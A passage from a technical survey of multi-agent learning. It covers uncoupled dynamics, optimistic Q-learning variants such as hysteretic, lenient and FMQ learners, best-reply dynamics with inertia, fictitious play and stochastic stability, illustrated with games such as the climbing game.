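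Hart and Mas-Colell's 2006 paper allows random choices and some memory in a repeated game. Even with random choices, if agents remember only the last round, no fixed rule makes play settle at a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. An agent that is already playing a best reply must keep its action, because for all it knows the current profile is the only equilibrium. In one of the paper's counterexamples, whenever one agent plays its part of the equilibrium, the other is already best-replying with a different action, so play never reaches the equilibrium. The impossibility result does not hold for two-player games with unique best replies.

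The problem goes away if agents remember one more round. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's rule, an agent repeats its action if no agent changed its action between the last two rounds and its own action is a best reply. Otherwise it picks an action at random. With probability 1, the agents eventually play a pure equilibrium twice in a row and then stay there.

The rule searches blindly, without regard to how good an equilibrium is. In the loading-bay game, the two robots end up at the worse bay half the time, because the rule checks only whether an action is a best reply and never compares the payoffs of 10 and 6. The rule therefore meets the aim of reaching some equilibrium, but not the aim of reaching the best one.

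Agents need more memory to reach mixed equilibria. Agents that recall only a fixed number of the latest rounds can make their long-run frequencies of play approach an approximate equilibrium, but Hart and Mas-Colell prove that they cannot always do the same for the probabilities they use in each round. Agents with a finite memory that isn't limited to the latest rounds can do both. Once they find suitable frequencies, they store them and stop updating.

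Memory helps less without randomness. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) considers smooth dynamics in which agents keep extra internal states. If a finite game has an isolated equilibrium in which all players mix over all their actions, some such dynamics converge to it from nearby starting points. But the paper also constructs two games for which no single dynamics can learn the equilibria of both.

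All these positive results assume that agents know their own payoff functions. Babichenko proved that no completely uncoupled rule makes play converge with probability 1 to a pure equilibrium in almost all games that have one. An earlier version of Babichenko's paper covers only rules with finite memory, but shows that these cannot achieve even the weaker goal of making the share of rounds spent at pure equilibria tend to 1. However, Babichenko also constructed a completely uncoupled rule with finite memory under which, from some round on, the agents always play a Nash ε-equilibrium, an approximate equilibrium where no agent can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

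Exploration causes much of the difficulty, because an agent that tries another action to check its current one moves play away from the equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell expected that agents would have to keep experimenting even at an apparent equilibrium, and that a fixed rule could therefore at best be near equilibrium with high probability. For this reason, payoff-based rules usually come with a guarantee that play will be at an equilibrium most of the time. Babichenko's theorem does not exclude a rule that keeps play at an equilibrium in 99% of rounds.

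Even a rule that works may take many rounds. In an uncoupled process, agents convey information about their payoffs only through their actions. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) explains that the number of rounds needed to find an equilibrium therefore equals, up to a logarithmic factor, the amount of communication needed to find it.

### What a shared random signal adds

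Suppose two robots share a narrow aisle, and each can drive carefully or fast.

| | Robot 2 careful | Robot 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 careful** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Robot 1 fast** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The pure equilibria, in which exactly one robot drives fast, have a welfare of 9. In the mixed equilibrium, each robot is careful two-thirds of the time, and welfare averages 9.33.

Now suppose both robots see the same random number every round and use it to choose their actions. In half the rounds both are careful, in a quarter only robot 1 goes fast, and in the remaining quarter only robot 2 does. Each robot averages 5.25, a total of 10.5. A robot that ignored the number and always drove fast would also average 5.25, and one that was always careful would average 5, so neither gains by ignoring it. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent can do better on average by committing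 to one fixed action while the others carry on as before.

The arrangement is a coarse equilibrium, so it holds only if agents compare following the signal throughout with ignoring it throughout. A robot that has just seen the signal for both to be careful would gain 1 by going fast.

Agents don't need a signal to reach some coarse correlated equilibrium. If each agent's long-run average payoff is at least as high as its best fixed action would have earned in hindsight, the frequencies of their joint actions converge to the set of such equilibria. But this does not tell a designer which one they will reach. *Learning to Play Efficient Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (Borowski, Marden and Shamma, 2018) gives a rule that reaches an efficient one with high probability, but the rule depends on a common random signal. An engineer could provide the signal without any messages during play by giving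 every agent the same random number generator and a synchronised clock. This would not help the row agent in Marden, Young and Pao's game, however, because random numbers contain no information about the column agent's payoffs.

### Hardness in games with states

In a Markov game, the agents' joint actions also change a state, which affects later payoffs. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) shows that even coarse correlated equilibria are hard to find in these games if the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD holds. PPAD is a class of search problems that includes computing a Nash equilibrium, and the hypothesis is that one of its standard problems takes exponential time to solve. If it does, then for any fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm finds these equilibria when the allowed error shrinks as a suitable inverse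 power of the game's size.

They prove that it is hard to find a reasonably short list of policies, with the agents randomising independently within each entry, whose average is close to an equilibrium. Independent learners that converged quickly would produce such a list as they played. A central computer with a full description of the game would face the same obstacle, so better information alone does not remove it. Shared randomness can remove it in some cases. Yorulmaz and colleagues cite a polynomial-time algorithm that uses common random bits, although its guarantee covers only deviations that ignore past play.

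They also give an algorithm that needs no shared randomness and works when all agents run it. Each agent gradually shifts its probabilities towards actions that have done well. It learns slowly for the early steps of an episode and faster for the later ones, so that the situations its later choices must handle change little between episodes. After T episodes of H steps, the most any agent could gain by deviating is at most a constant times

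T^(−3/(3H+1))

Halving this bound takes about 2.5 times as many episodes when each episode has one step, and about 1,300 times as many when each has ten.

For discounted games, the algorithm ignores everything after a cut-off step. The number of episodes needed for the guarantee then grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε, where ε is the accuracy, but more slowly than exponentially. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, where an agent's total discounted cost can be as high as 10, the cut-off comes after 51 steps and the formula still requires more than 10⁶⁶ episodes.

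This version also assumes that after each episode every agent learns exactly what each of its actions would have been worth in every state. Agents that see only the states, their own actions and their own costs must repeat each policy many times to estimate those values. They also need a guarantee that, as long as everyone explores a little, play reaches every state often enough. In tests on four small games, the possible gain from deviating fell over 1,000 episodes with full information and over 500,000 without it.

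## Changing how agents weigh bad payoffs

In the climbing game, plain Q-learning leads both agents to avoid action a because it gives a bad payoff the same weight whether the action is poor or the partner was exploring. The simplest fix keeps the Q-table and the exploration and changes only how much a bad payoff counts, which requires a few extra constants but no messages.

### Never lowering an estimate

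Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, took this idea to its limit. Under their method, distributed Q-learning, an agent assumes that its partners will learn to play well, so it remembers only the best result that each action has produced:

Q(s, a) ← max( Q(s, a), r + γ · maxᵤ Q(s′, u) )

Despite the name, the agents share no information. Their estimates can only rise, so they have to start at or below the lowest possible payoff, which is −30 in the climbing game. Once the agents have tried all nine action profiles, agent 1 values a, b and c at 11, 7 and 5, and agent 2 values them at 11, 7 and 6, so both choose a.

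In the penalty game, the estimates for a and c both end up at 10, and agents that picked between them at random would keep failing to coordinate. Each agent therefore stores its chosen action separately and replaces it only when another action has a strictly higher estimate. If the pair first earns 10 at (a, a), both agents receive that payoff in the same round, so a becomes the only action either of them values at 10, and both choose it. When exploration later takes them to (c, c), the estimate for c also rises to 10, but neither agent switches. This works only if both agents follow the rule.

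Lauer and Riedmiller's method provably finds an optimal joint policy in any team game without randomness, including games with several states, if the agents keep their estimates in tables. Babichenko's impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns rules that must work in almost all games, and team games are a small special class. The agents can also explore at a constant rate, since a partner's exploration can never lower an estimate, so the designer does not have to tune an exploration schedule.

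The same optimism backfires outside team games. In Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma, a player can get at most 0.8 from B and 0.5 from A. Both players therefore choose B, receive 0.2 every round and never lower their estimate of 0.8 for B.

### Why optimists mistake luck for cooperation

Random payoffs break the guarantee even in team games. In the partly random climbing game, (b, b) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability. A distributed Q-learner keeps 14 as its estimate for b and doesn't lower it after a zero, so it ranks b above a.

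The agent cannot easily avoid this mistake, because the two actions produce similar histories. Action a yielded 11 the few times the partner also played a, and 0 or −30 otherwise. Action b sometimes yielded 14 and at other times less. The low payoffs are good evidence against b but misleading evidence against a, and the agent discards both. A wind turbine using this rule would favour the yaw angle it happened to hold during the strongest gust.

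### Two learning rates

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Hysteretic Q-Learning* (2007), proposed that agents discount bad payoffs without ignoring them. A hysteretic learner first works out the new result, δ = r + γ · maxᵤ Q(s′, u), and then uses one of two learning rates:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · δ  if δ ≥ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← (1 − β) · Q(s, a) + β · δ  otherwise

Here α is larger than β. Setting β equal to α gives plain Q-learning, and setting β to 0 gives an agent that never lowers an estimate.

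In a game with one state, if the partner's behaviour stays fixed, the estimate hovers around the value Q at which the upward and downward corrections balance:

α · Σ p(r) · (r − Q), over payoffs r above Q = β · Σ p(r) · (Q − r), over payoffs r below Q

where p(r) is the probability of payoff r. The table applies this to agent 1 in the climbing game, with a partner that chooses at random and β at a tenth of α. In the fully random version, every profile pays one of two amounts with equal chance, such as 10 or 12 at (a, a), 14 or 0 at (b, b), and 5 or −65 when one agent plays a and the other b.

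| Payoffs | Learner | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Plain Q-learning | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 |
| Fixed | Hysteretic | 6.7 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Fixed | Distributed | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Fully random | Plain Q-learning | −6.3 | −5.7 | 3.7 |
| Fully random | Hysteretic | 7.0 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Fully random | Distributed | 12 | 14 | 12 |

With fixed payoffs, the hysteretic learner ranks a first. With fully random payoffs, it ranks a last.

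Even in the partly random game, two requirements on β conflict. For both agents to rank a first against a random partner, β must be less than about a seventh of α. But an agent settled at (b, b) values that profile at 14/(1 + β/α), which is below 11 only if β is more than about a quarter of α. Hysteretic agents can still succeed if they settle at (a, a) before they have met often at (b, b).

### Forgiveness that fades

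Lenient learning gets round this conflict by changing the degree of optimism over time. Panait, Sullivan and Luke proposed it for games with a single state, and Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, extended it to games with several. Each action has its own temperature T, which starts at 50 and shrinks by 0.5% whenever the agent plays that action. The agent always learns from a payoff at or above its estimate. It learns from a lower one with probability

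1 − e^(−1/(θT))

where θ sets how long the forgiveness lasts. With θ = 1, the agent accepts about 2% of bad payoffs at first, 39% after some 640 plays of the action and 99% after about 1,100. It begins almost like a distributed Q-learner and ends as a plain one, by which time its partner should be playing more sensibly.

The temperatures also control softmax exploration, which stops once the average temperature falls below 2. Wei and Luke found that this abrupt stop helped, because agents that kept exploring after they had stopped forgiving low payoffs sometimes found the best profile and then lost it.

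The method is sensitive to starting values. In the climbing game, success fell quickly once the initial estimates rose above 10, because a forgiving agent is slow to correct an estimate that is too high. The constant θ is also hard to set in advance. It ranged from 1 to 10 million across games, with 10 million for the ordinary climbing game and 10 for the fully random one, so a designer who does not know how random the payoffs are would have to find it by trial. Wei and Luke still describe their method as easy to tune, since most games needed a change to θ at most.

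### Counting how often the best payoff recurs

Kapetanakis and Kudenko instead used how often an action's best payoff recurs. A payoff that came from a partner's good move should recur nearly every time once the partner has learned that move, while one that came from luck will keep recurring only some of the time. Their method is called FMQ, for frequency maximum Q-value. In *A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat developed recursive FMQ, which copes better with exploration by other agents.

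For each action, the agent keeps an ordinary average Q, the best payoff so far Qmax, and an estimate F of how often that best payoff occurs. A new record sets F to 1. After that, F moves 1% of the way towards 1 whenever the action matches the record, and 1% of the way towards 0 whenever it falls short. The agent values the action at

E = (1 − F) · Q + F · Qmax

and, as in distributed Q-learning, changes its chosen action only when another has a higher value. In the partly random climbing game, an agent settled at (b, b) has F near 0.5 and Q near 7, so b is worth about 10.5. At (a, a), F is near 1 and a is worth about 11. The order is right, though only just.

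Recursive FMQ works only in single-state games and relies on payoffs repeating exactly. A turbine's power reading almost never repeats exactly, so F would drift towards 0 after each record high and the agent would become a plain averaging learner again.

### How the methods compared

In their 2012 survey, Matignon and colleagues ran these methods on the three versions of the climbing game. They left out lenient learning because they found it too hard to tune. Each figure is the share of 500 trials that ended with the agents' preferred actions forming the best profile.

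| Method | Fixed payoffs | Partly random | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Trials lasted between 1,000 and 5,000 rounds, depending on the method. Matignon and colleagues chose the settings by trial and error, so the results show roughly what each method can do when tuned for the game.

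Wei and Luke later ran 10,000 trials per game, with their own tuning. In the fully random version, lenient learners found the best profile in 90% of trials, and SOoN, which extends recursive FMQ to games with states, did so in 87%. The original FMQ and distributed Q-learning each found it in 39%, hysteretic learners in 26% and plain Q-learning in 18%. The rise from 0% to 26% for hysteretic learners shows how much these figures depend on the settings.

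The 2012 survey also tested the penalty game with two to five agents. With fixed payoffs, all four methods succeeded in at least 91% of trials. The next table shows the results when the payoff was randomly 12 or 6 for the second-best group of equilibria and always 10 for the best.

| Agents | Distributed | Hysteretic | Recursive FMQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 0% | 98% | 99% |
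| 4 | 0% | 14% | 92% |
| 5 | 0% | 56% | 94% |

Distributed Q-learning failed every time because it ranks a chance payoff of 12 above the best profile's 10. Hysteretic learners did worse with four agents than with three, probably in part because Matignon and colleagues also cut β from half of α to a tenth of it. By the balance equation, a hysteretic learner values a payoff of 12 or 6 at 10 with the larger β, equal to the best profile, and at about 11.5 with the smaller one. Group size may also have contributed, since plain Q-learning got worse at the same point. The success of recursive FMQ is harder to explain, since its formula gives a steady mix of 12s and 6s a value of 10.5, which should also beat 10.

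Forgiving agents can incur more penalties because of their optimism. In one of the survey's games, two predators hunted a prey on a 10 × 10 grid. A capture gave a reward of 10, and both predators lost 50 if they collided or one attacked without support. Hysteretic learners made about 40 captures per trial at the end of training and distributed Q-learners about 25, while plain Q-learners made the fewest. Over the last 1,000 trials, plain Q-learners received 2,325 penalties, hysteretic learners 3,333 and distributed Q-learners 6,109. A designer whose robots can damage one another may prefer a method that makes fewer captures but incurs fewer penalties.

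### Deep independent learners

Deep Q-networks replace the table with a neural network, which trains on a stored sample of past experience. Researchers have adapted both hysteretic and lenient learning to these networks. A deep hysteretic learner shrinks any correction that would lower an estimate, and a deep lenient learner skips many such corrections early in training. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) still describes hysteretic rates as a standard component that designers can add to other algorithms, but one that eases only one aspect of non-stationarity.

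Random payoffs remain the main difficulty for hysteretic and lenient agents. In *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lenient agents were more likely than hysteretic ones to learn the best policy on tasks in which agents carry objects together. But neither kind consistently learned near-optimal play when Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018) stretched the climbing game over many steps in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their own agents did, by discarding episodes whose total reward fell outside a range that widened during training. *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2023) tested object transport with several kinds of random reward. Agents built on a model of human memory learned faster and coordinated better than the deep hysteretic and lenient learners.

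*I2Q* has each agent learn as if its partners always chose the best response. The paper's proof of convergence to an optimal policy covers only deterministic environments.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give optimism a firmer mathematical basis. Their agents judge an action by a weighted average that favours high outcomes, κ⁻¹ · log E[e^(κQ)], where a larger κ means more optimism and a κ near 0 gives the ordinary average. On a task where two agents balance a ball on a table, the best setting scored 169.2, against 167.9 for hysteretic and 167.1 for plain Q-learning. These gaps are smaller than the spread across each method's ten runs. The version for independent agents assumes that state changes are deterministic.

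### Policy-gradient learners and exploration

Policy-gradient methods adjust an agent's action probabilities directly. In one common form, decentralised softmax policy gradient, each agent raises the probability of actions that do well on average against its partners' current policies. With finitely many states and actions and exact updates, the agents provably approach a Nash equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one. This kind of averaging over partners' current behaviour misleads agents in the climbing game.

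With continuous actions, such as a motor's torque, exact updates are impractical, so most programs restrict each agent to a Gaussian, a bell curve around one preferred action. Zhang, Balim and Li (2026), in *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a game in which this restriction ruins exploration. Each agent picks a number and gets a bonus if it is near −0.5 or 0.5, but also a penalty that grows with distance from 0. Near −0.5, the agent also has at most a 0.5% chance per try of completing its part of a far more valuable joint goal.

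A bell curve centred on 0 cannot shift weight to both bonuses at once, and each update instead narrows it until the agent hardly ever tries −0.5. Under the theorem's conditions, each agent has a probability of at most 0.45 of ever completing its part, so the probability that all n agents do so is at most 0.45ⁿ, or about 20% for two agents and 0.03% for ten. Forgiving bad payoffs does not help when the agents never receive the good ones.

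Their remedy represents each policy with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps, and can favour several separate actions at once. They report consistent gains on simulated robots and on a test based on the video game StarCraft. However, the algorithm they build on includes every agent's actions in its training data, so the agents are independent only when they act.

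## Adding inertia so that agents do not all switch at once

Agents can value their actions correctly and still miscoordinate because they all act on those values at the same time. Suppose two robots are trying to meet, with robot 1 at bay A and robot 2 at bay B, and each next goes to the bay where it last saw the other. Robot 1 goes to B while robot 2 goes to A. Each move would have been right if the other robot had stayed where it was, but because both move every time, they will swap bays forever.

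Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, proved that two agents usually end up in this kind of loop. Their agents have the same randomly drawn payoffs and switch to a best reply every round. If they have enough actions, there is at least a 95% probability that they are alternating between two profiles within ten rounds. In simulations with three or more agents, play usually reached an equilibrium.

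Larger groups can still loop when their payoffs have a regular structure. Suppose ten drivers choose between two identical roads every day, and a trip takes as many minutes as there are drivers on the road. If all ten start on the first road, each expects a one-minute trip on the second, so they all switch. The next day they all switch back for the same reason.

Inertia breaks the loop. If each robot that wants to switch stays put with probability q, exactly one of them moves with probability 2q(1 − q), and then they meet. Otherwise they are still apart and try again, so they need on average

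1 / (2q(1 − q))

rounds. This is two rounds at q = 0.5 and about 5.6 at q = 0.9. It is also 5.6 at q = 0.1, because the robots then usually move together.

Larger groups need more inertia. With six drivers on one road and four on the other, all six want to move, but the roads balance only if exactly one does. The chance of that on a given day is 9% if each driver stays put with probability q = 0.5, and 40% if q = 5/6.

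### The best-reply process with inertia

Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, describe the process for Markov games. In a repeated game, each agent starts with any action and then does the following every round:

1. It looks at what the other agents did in the last round and works out its best replies.
2. If its present action is one of them, it keeps that action.
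3. Otherwise it keeps its present action with probability q, and with probability 1 − q it switches to one of its best replies, picked at random.

The agent has to know its own payoff function and see everyone's actions, so the rule is uncoupled but not completely uncoupled. Because the rule is uncoupled and remembers only one round, Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem implies that it cannot settle at a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. It does settle at one in every weakly acyclic game, a result that Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, credit to the economist H. Peyton Young.

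A best-reply path is a sequence of action profiles in which one agent at a time switches to a best reply that gives it a strictly higher payoff than its current action. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every profile, at least one such path leads to a pure equilibrium, even if other paths cycle.

To prove that the process reaches an equilibrium, let n be the number of agents, m the largest number of actions any of them has, and L the number of steps within which a best-reply path can reach an equilibrium from any profile. The process follows the next step of such a path if one particular agent switches to one particular best reply and all the others stay where they are. The first event has a probability of at least (1 − q)/m. Each of the other agents stays with a probability of at least q, since those already playing a best reply stay for certain. The process therefore follows the whole path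 with a probability of at least

p = [ qⁿ⁻¹ (1 − q) / m ]ᴸ

Once the agents reach an equilibrium, none of them has a better reply, so none of them moves again. Every block of L rounds therefore has a chance of at least p of ending at an equilibrium, wherever it starts. The chance that the agents have not reached an equilibrium after k blocks is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows. Without inertia, q and p would both be zero and the argument would fail.

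The proof also shows that the average wait is at most L/p rounds, but this bound is very loose. In the climbing game, L is 2 and best replies are unique, so the factor m drops out. With q = 0.5, the bound is 32 rounds, while the true average is at most four.

In large games the wait can be finite but very long. No efficient method is known for finding a pure equilibrium in general, even in potential games, which are all weakly acyclic. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2025) also show, in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, that best replies take exponentially many steps to reach a Nash equilibrium in some potential games.

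### Potential games and other weakly acyclic games

In a potential game, a single function φ of the action profile tracks every agent's incentives. Whenever one agent changes its action from aᵢ to a′ᵢ while the others stay put,

uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = φ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Each step of a best-reply path raises φ, so the path never returns to an earlier profile. Since there are finitely many profiles, it must stop, and it can stop only where no agent has a better reply. Every potential game is therefore weakly acyclic, including every team game, where the common payoff serves as φ.

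The potential function φ need not measure welfare. Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma is a potential game, with φ equal to 0 if both players choose A, 0.3 if only one chooses B and 0.5 if both do. Best replies lead to (B, B), which has the highest φ but the lowest welfare.

A designer who controls the payoffs can correct this. In traffic games, where each driver's delay depends on how many others use the same roads, Marden (2007), in *Learning in Large-Scale Games and Cooperative Control*, gives a toll that makes total delay, with its sign reversed, the potential. If a road with k drivers has a delay of c(k), the toll is

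(k − 1) · [ c(k) − c(k − 1) ]

Suppose ten drivers choose between a road that always takes 10 minutes and one that takes k minutes with k drivers on it. Without tolls, nine or ten of them take the second road, for a total travel time of 91 or 100 minutes. A toll equivalent to k − 1 minutes on the second road makes driving there equivalent to 2k − 1 minutes. Five drivers then use it, and total travel time falls to 75 minutes, the lowest possible. On other networks, worse equilibria may remain alongside the best one.

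Definitions of weak acyclicity differ in which switches they allow. *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games* (Marden, Young and colleagues, 2009) allows any switch that raises an agent's payoff, not only a switch to a best reply, and gives an example in which this difference matters.

| | Agent 2 plays L | Agent 2 plays C | Agent 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays U** | 0, 0 | 0.1, 0 | 1, 1 |
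| **Agent 1 plays M** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays D** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

From (M, L), best replies lead through (M, C), (D, C) and (D, L) back to (M, L). Only one agent would gain by moving at each of these profiles, so inertia slows the loop without ending it. To escape, agent 1 must answer C with U, which gives it only 0.1 instead of the 1 it could get from D. Agent 2 then moves to R, and both receive 1. If agents choose at random among all the actions that would increase their payoff, the proof above works for this game too.

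Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, sets out both versions and shows that a game is weakly acyclic if and only if one can score its profiles so that, at every profile except the equilibria, some allowed switch raises the score. One such score is minus the number of steps to the nearest equilibrium. Games in which players take turns and see all earlier moves are always weakly acyclic, even though best replies can cycle in them.

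Johnston and colleagues studied how common weakly acyclic games are among games that have at least one pure equilibrium and in which no agent is ever indifferent between two of its actions. As the number of agents grows, the share of these games in which best replies can lead from any non-equilibrium profile to every equilibrium, including the worst one, approaches 100%. With three agents and very many actions, the share is already about 98.7%. With two agents and many actions, hardly any of the games are weakly acyclic under best replies, but nearly all are if agents can switch to any action that improves their payoff. These shares weight every possible game equally, whereas the games engineers meet have more structure.

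### The climbing game under inertia

The climbing game is a team game, so the process always settles. The table shows the process from each of the nine possible starting profiles, with the same inertia for both agents.

| Start | Agent 1's best reply | Agent 2's best reply | Chance of ending at (a, a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, a) | a | a | 1 |
| (a, b) | b | a | 1/2 |
| (b, a) | a | b | 1/2 |
| (a, c) | b | a | 1/2 |
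| (c, a) | a | c | 1/2 |
| (b, b) | b | b | 0 |
| (b, c) | b | b | 0 |
| (c, b) | b | c | 0 |
| (c, c) | b | c | 0 |

From (c, c), the pair follows the same path as Claus and Boutilier's learners and always ends at (b, b), with a payoff of 7. From (a, b), the pair ends at (b, b) if only agent 1 moves and at (a, a) if only agent 2 moves. If both move, they reach (b, a), where the same possibilities arise with the agents' roles swapped, so the pair is equally likely to end at (a, a) or (b, b). From (a, c), the pair passes through (b, c) to (b, b) if only agent 1 moves, ends at (a, a) if only agent 2 moves, and reaches (b, a) if both move. From (c, a), the pair ends at (a, a) if only agent 1 moves, reaches (c, c) if only agent 2 moves, and reaches (a, c) if both move.

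The last column adds up to 3, so agents that start at a profile chosen uniformly at random reach the payoff of 11 a third of the time and average about 8.3. Changing the inertia does not raise this average. If the two agents have different values of q, the individual halves shift but still add up to 2.

Like Hart and Mas-Colell's rule with two rounds of memory, the process does not use the size of the payoffs, so raising the payoff of (a, a) to 10,000 would not make the pair reach it more often. An advantage is that in the penalty game, the pair reaches one of the two best profiles two-thirds of the time from random starts, however large the penalty.

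In a team game, a designer can raise the chance of finding the best joint action by restarting the process on a fixed schedule. All agents receive the same payoff, so each can remember its own action from the best run and return to it at the end. With ten random restarts, the chance of finding (a, a) in the climbing game rises to about 98%. Otherwise, some agent must occasionally try an action that is not a best reply. Learning rules that give agents moods add such experiments while keeping a form of inertia, since content agents mostly repeat their actions.

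### Fictitious play with inertia

In the best-reply process, agents react only to the last round. In fictitious play, an older method, each agent counts how often every other agent has played each action, assumes that they will choose independently at those rates, and picks its best reply. This is impractical for large groups. With 100 drivers and ten roads, each driver would have to track 99 others and average the payoff of each road over 10⁹⁹ combinations of their choices.

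Marden, Arslan and Shamma (2009), in *Joint strategy fictitious play with inertia for potential games*, treat all the other agents as a single group. An agent then needs only the average payoff that each of its own actions would have earned so far, which it can update after every round:

Vᵢ(a, t + 1) = t/(t + 1) · Vᵢ(a, t) + 1/(t + 1) · uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ(t))

A driver choosing among ten roads tracks the average payoff of each. If the current road has the highest average, the driver stays on it. Otherwise, the driver switches to a road with the highest average with some probability strictly between 0 and 1, and stays on the current road with the remaining probability.

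The agent doesn't need to know its payoff function or watch the others, but after each round it must learn what every action would have earned, including those it did not take. A driver could get this from a traffic report covering all the roads, but a wind turbine could not get it from its power meter. Arslan and Yüksel's agents do without such reports by using Q-learning to estimate their best replies during long exploration phases, and they apply inertia between phases.

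Averaging alone stops the two robots from swapping bays. After missing each other twice, both value bay A at 5 and bay B at 3, and both go to A. Marden left open whether the method always settles without inertia when there are more than two agents, even in potential games. With inertia, play converges with probability 1 to a pure equilibrium in every potential game in which no agent is ever indifferent between two of its actions. The theorem also covers games in which φ only has to rise whenever an agent gains by switching.

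Marden's proof is easiest to follow for the version with fading memory, in which each new round gets a fixed weight ρ and older rounds count for less and less. Inertia gives the agents a positive chance of all repeating their current actions for many rounds, until the averages depend almost entirely on those actions. A single agent then switches to a better reply, φ rises, and the same steps repeat until the agents reach an equilibrium.

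Long memory makes this slow. In the climbing game, suppose the agents start at (c, c) and agent 1 moves to b. Agent 2 follows only once agent 1 has played b in more than five-sixths of all rounds. The pair still ends at (b, b), but if agent 1 played c for the first ten rounds, it must then play b for more than 50 before agent 2 switches.

Marden simulated 100 drivers on ten parallel roads, each with its own delay curve. Every driver who wanted to switch roads did so with probability 0.5. Each new day had a weight of 0.03 in a driver's average, so if all drivers kept to the same roads, those days would make up 90% of the average after about 76 days. The number of drivers on each road swung at first, then settled within the 200 days shown, with roughly equal delays on all ten roads.

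### Learning the others' actions from occasional messages

Aydın and Eksin (2021), in *Decentralized Inertial Best-Response with Voluntary and Limited Communication in Random Communication Networks*, drop the requirement that agents learn what their other actions would have earned. Each agent knows its own payoff function and uses messages from the others, sent over links that sometimes fail, to estimate how often each of them plays each action. It then best-responds to these estimates with inertia.

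Aydın and Eksin proved that play converges to a pure equilibrium in any weakly acyclic game with unique best replies at its equilibria, provided that when an agent repeats an action for long enough, the messages give every other agent a positive chance of learning it. This result covers more games than Marden, Arslan and Shamma's theorem, but it requires the agents to communicate.

An agent sends a message only when its behaviour is neither settled nor erratic and it believes that the recipient's estimate of that behaviour is out of date. The message contains only the agent's most frequent action and how often the agent plays it. The recipient returns a one-bit acknowledgement so that the sender can keep track of what the recipient knows, but the acknowledgement may also get lost.

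In simulations, 20 agents had to spread out over 20 targets, and each message had a 60% chance of arriving. Two versions of the method used 44% and 46% of the links on average and converged about as fast as agents that tried to send to everyone in every round. This comparison is imperfect because the agents that always tried to send had an inertia of 0.9 and the others 0.3. A version in which agents sent whenever they were not too erratic used 90% of the links and converged more slowly.

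In another test with less inertia and faster-fading memory, Aydın and Eksin loosened the conditions for sending messages and found that the agents sent fewer overall, using 27% of the links. The agents sent more messages in the first few rounds, which let them settle on separate targets sooner, and they had little to report after that.

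## Adding lasting exploration and working out where it leads

From random starts in the climbing game, agents that follow the best-reply process with inertia end at (b, b) two-thirds of the time and stay there. Suppose each agent now also makes a mistake with a small probability ε in every round, picking one of its actions at random. At (b, b), agent 1 will sooner or later play a by mistake. Agent 2's best reply to a is a, so if agent 2 moves before agent 1 corrects itself, the pair reaches (a, a) and its payoff of 11.

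Because the mistakes never stop, the pair eventually leaves (a, a) as well, so its average payoff depends on how much time it spends at each profile. At either equilibrium, four single-agent mistakes are possible, since each of the two agents has two other actions. At (b, b), the pair moves to (a, a) half the time after either agent mistakenly plays a, and never after the other two mistakes. At (a, a), each of the four mistakes leads to (b, b) half the time. The pair is therefore twice as likely to leave the better equilibrium as the worse one, and for small ε it spends only about a third of its time at (a, a). Its average payoff is about 8.3, no more than it would get from random starts without mistakes.

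Lasting exploration helps only if agents leave bad profiles less easily than this and stay at good ones longer. Game theorists have a method for checking whether a given rule achieves that.

### Counting the mistakes

The method treats the agents as a Markov chain perturbed by exploration. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state, so the state has to include everything the agents remember, such as any baselines. As long as ε is above zero and exploration can lead from any state to any other, the long-run share of time spent in each state does not depend on the starting state. A state is stochastically stable if its share does not vanish as ε goes to zero.

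Marden and colleagues describe how to find these states:

1. Set ε to zero and find the recurrence classes, the smallest sets of states that the process never leaves once it has entered them. In the climbing game they are (a, a) and (b, b). A class can also be a loop, such as two robots that swap bays forever.
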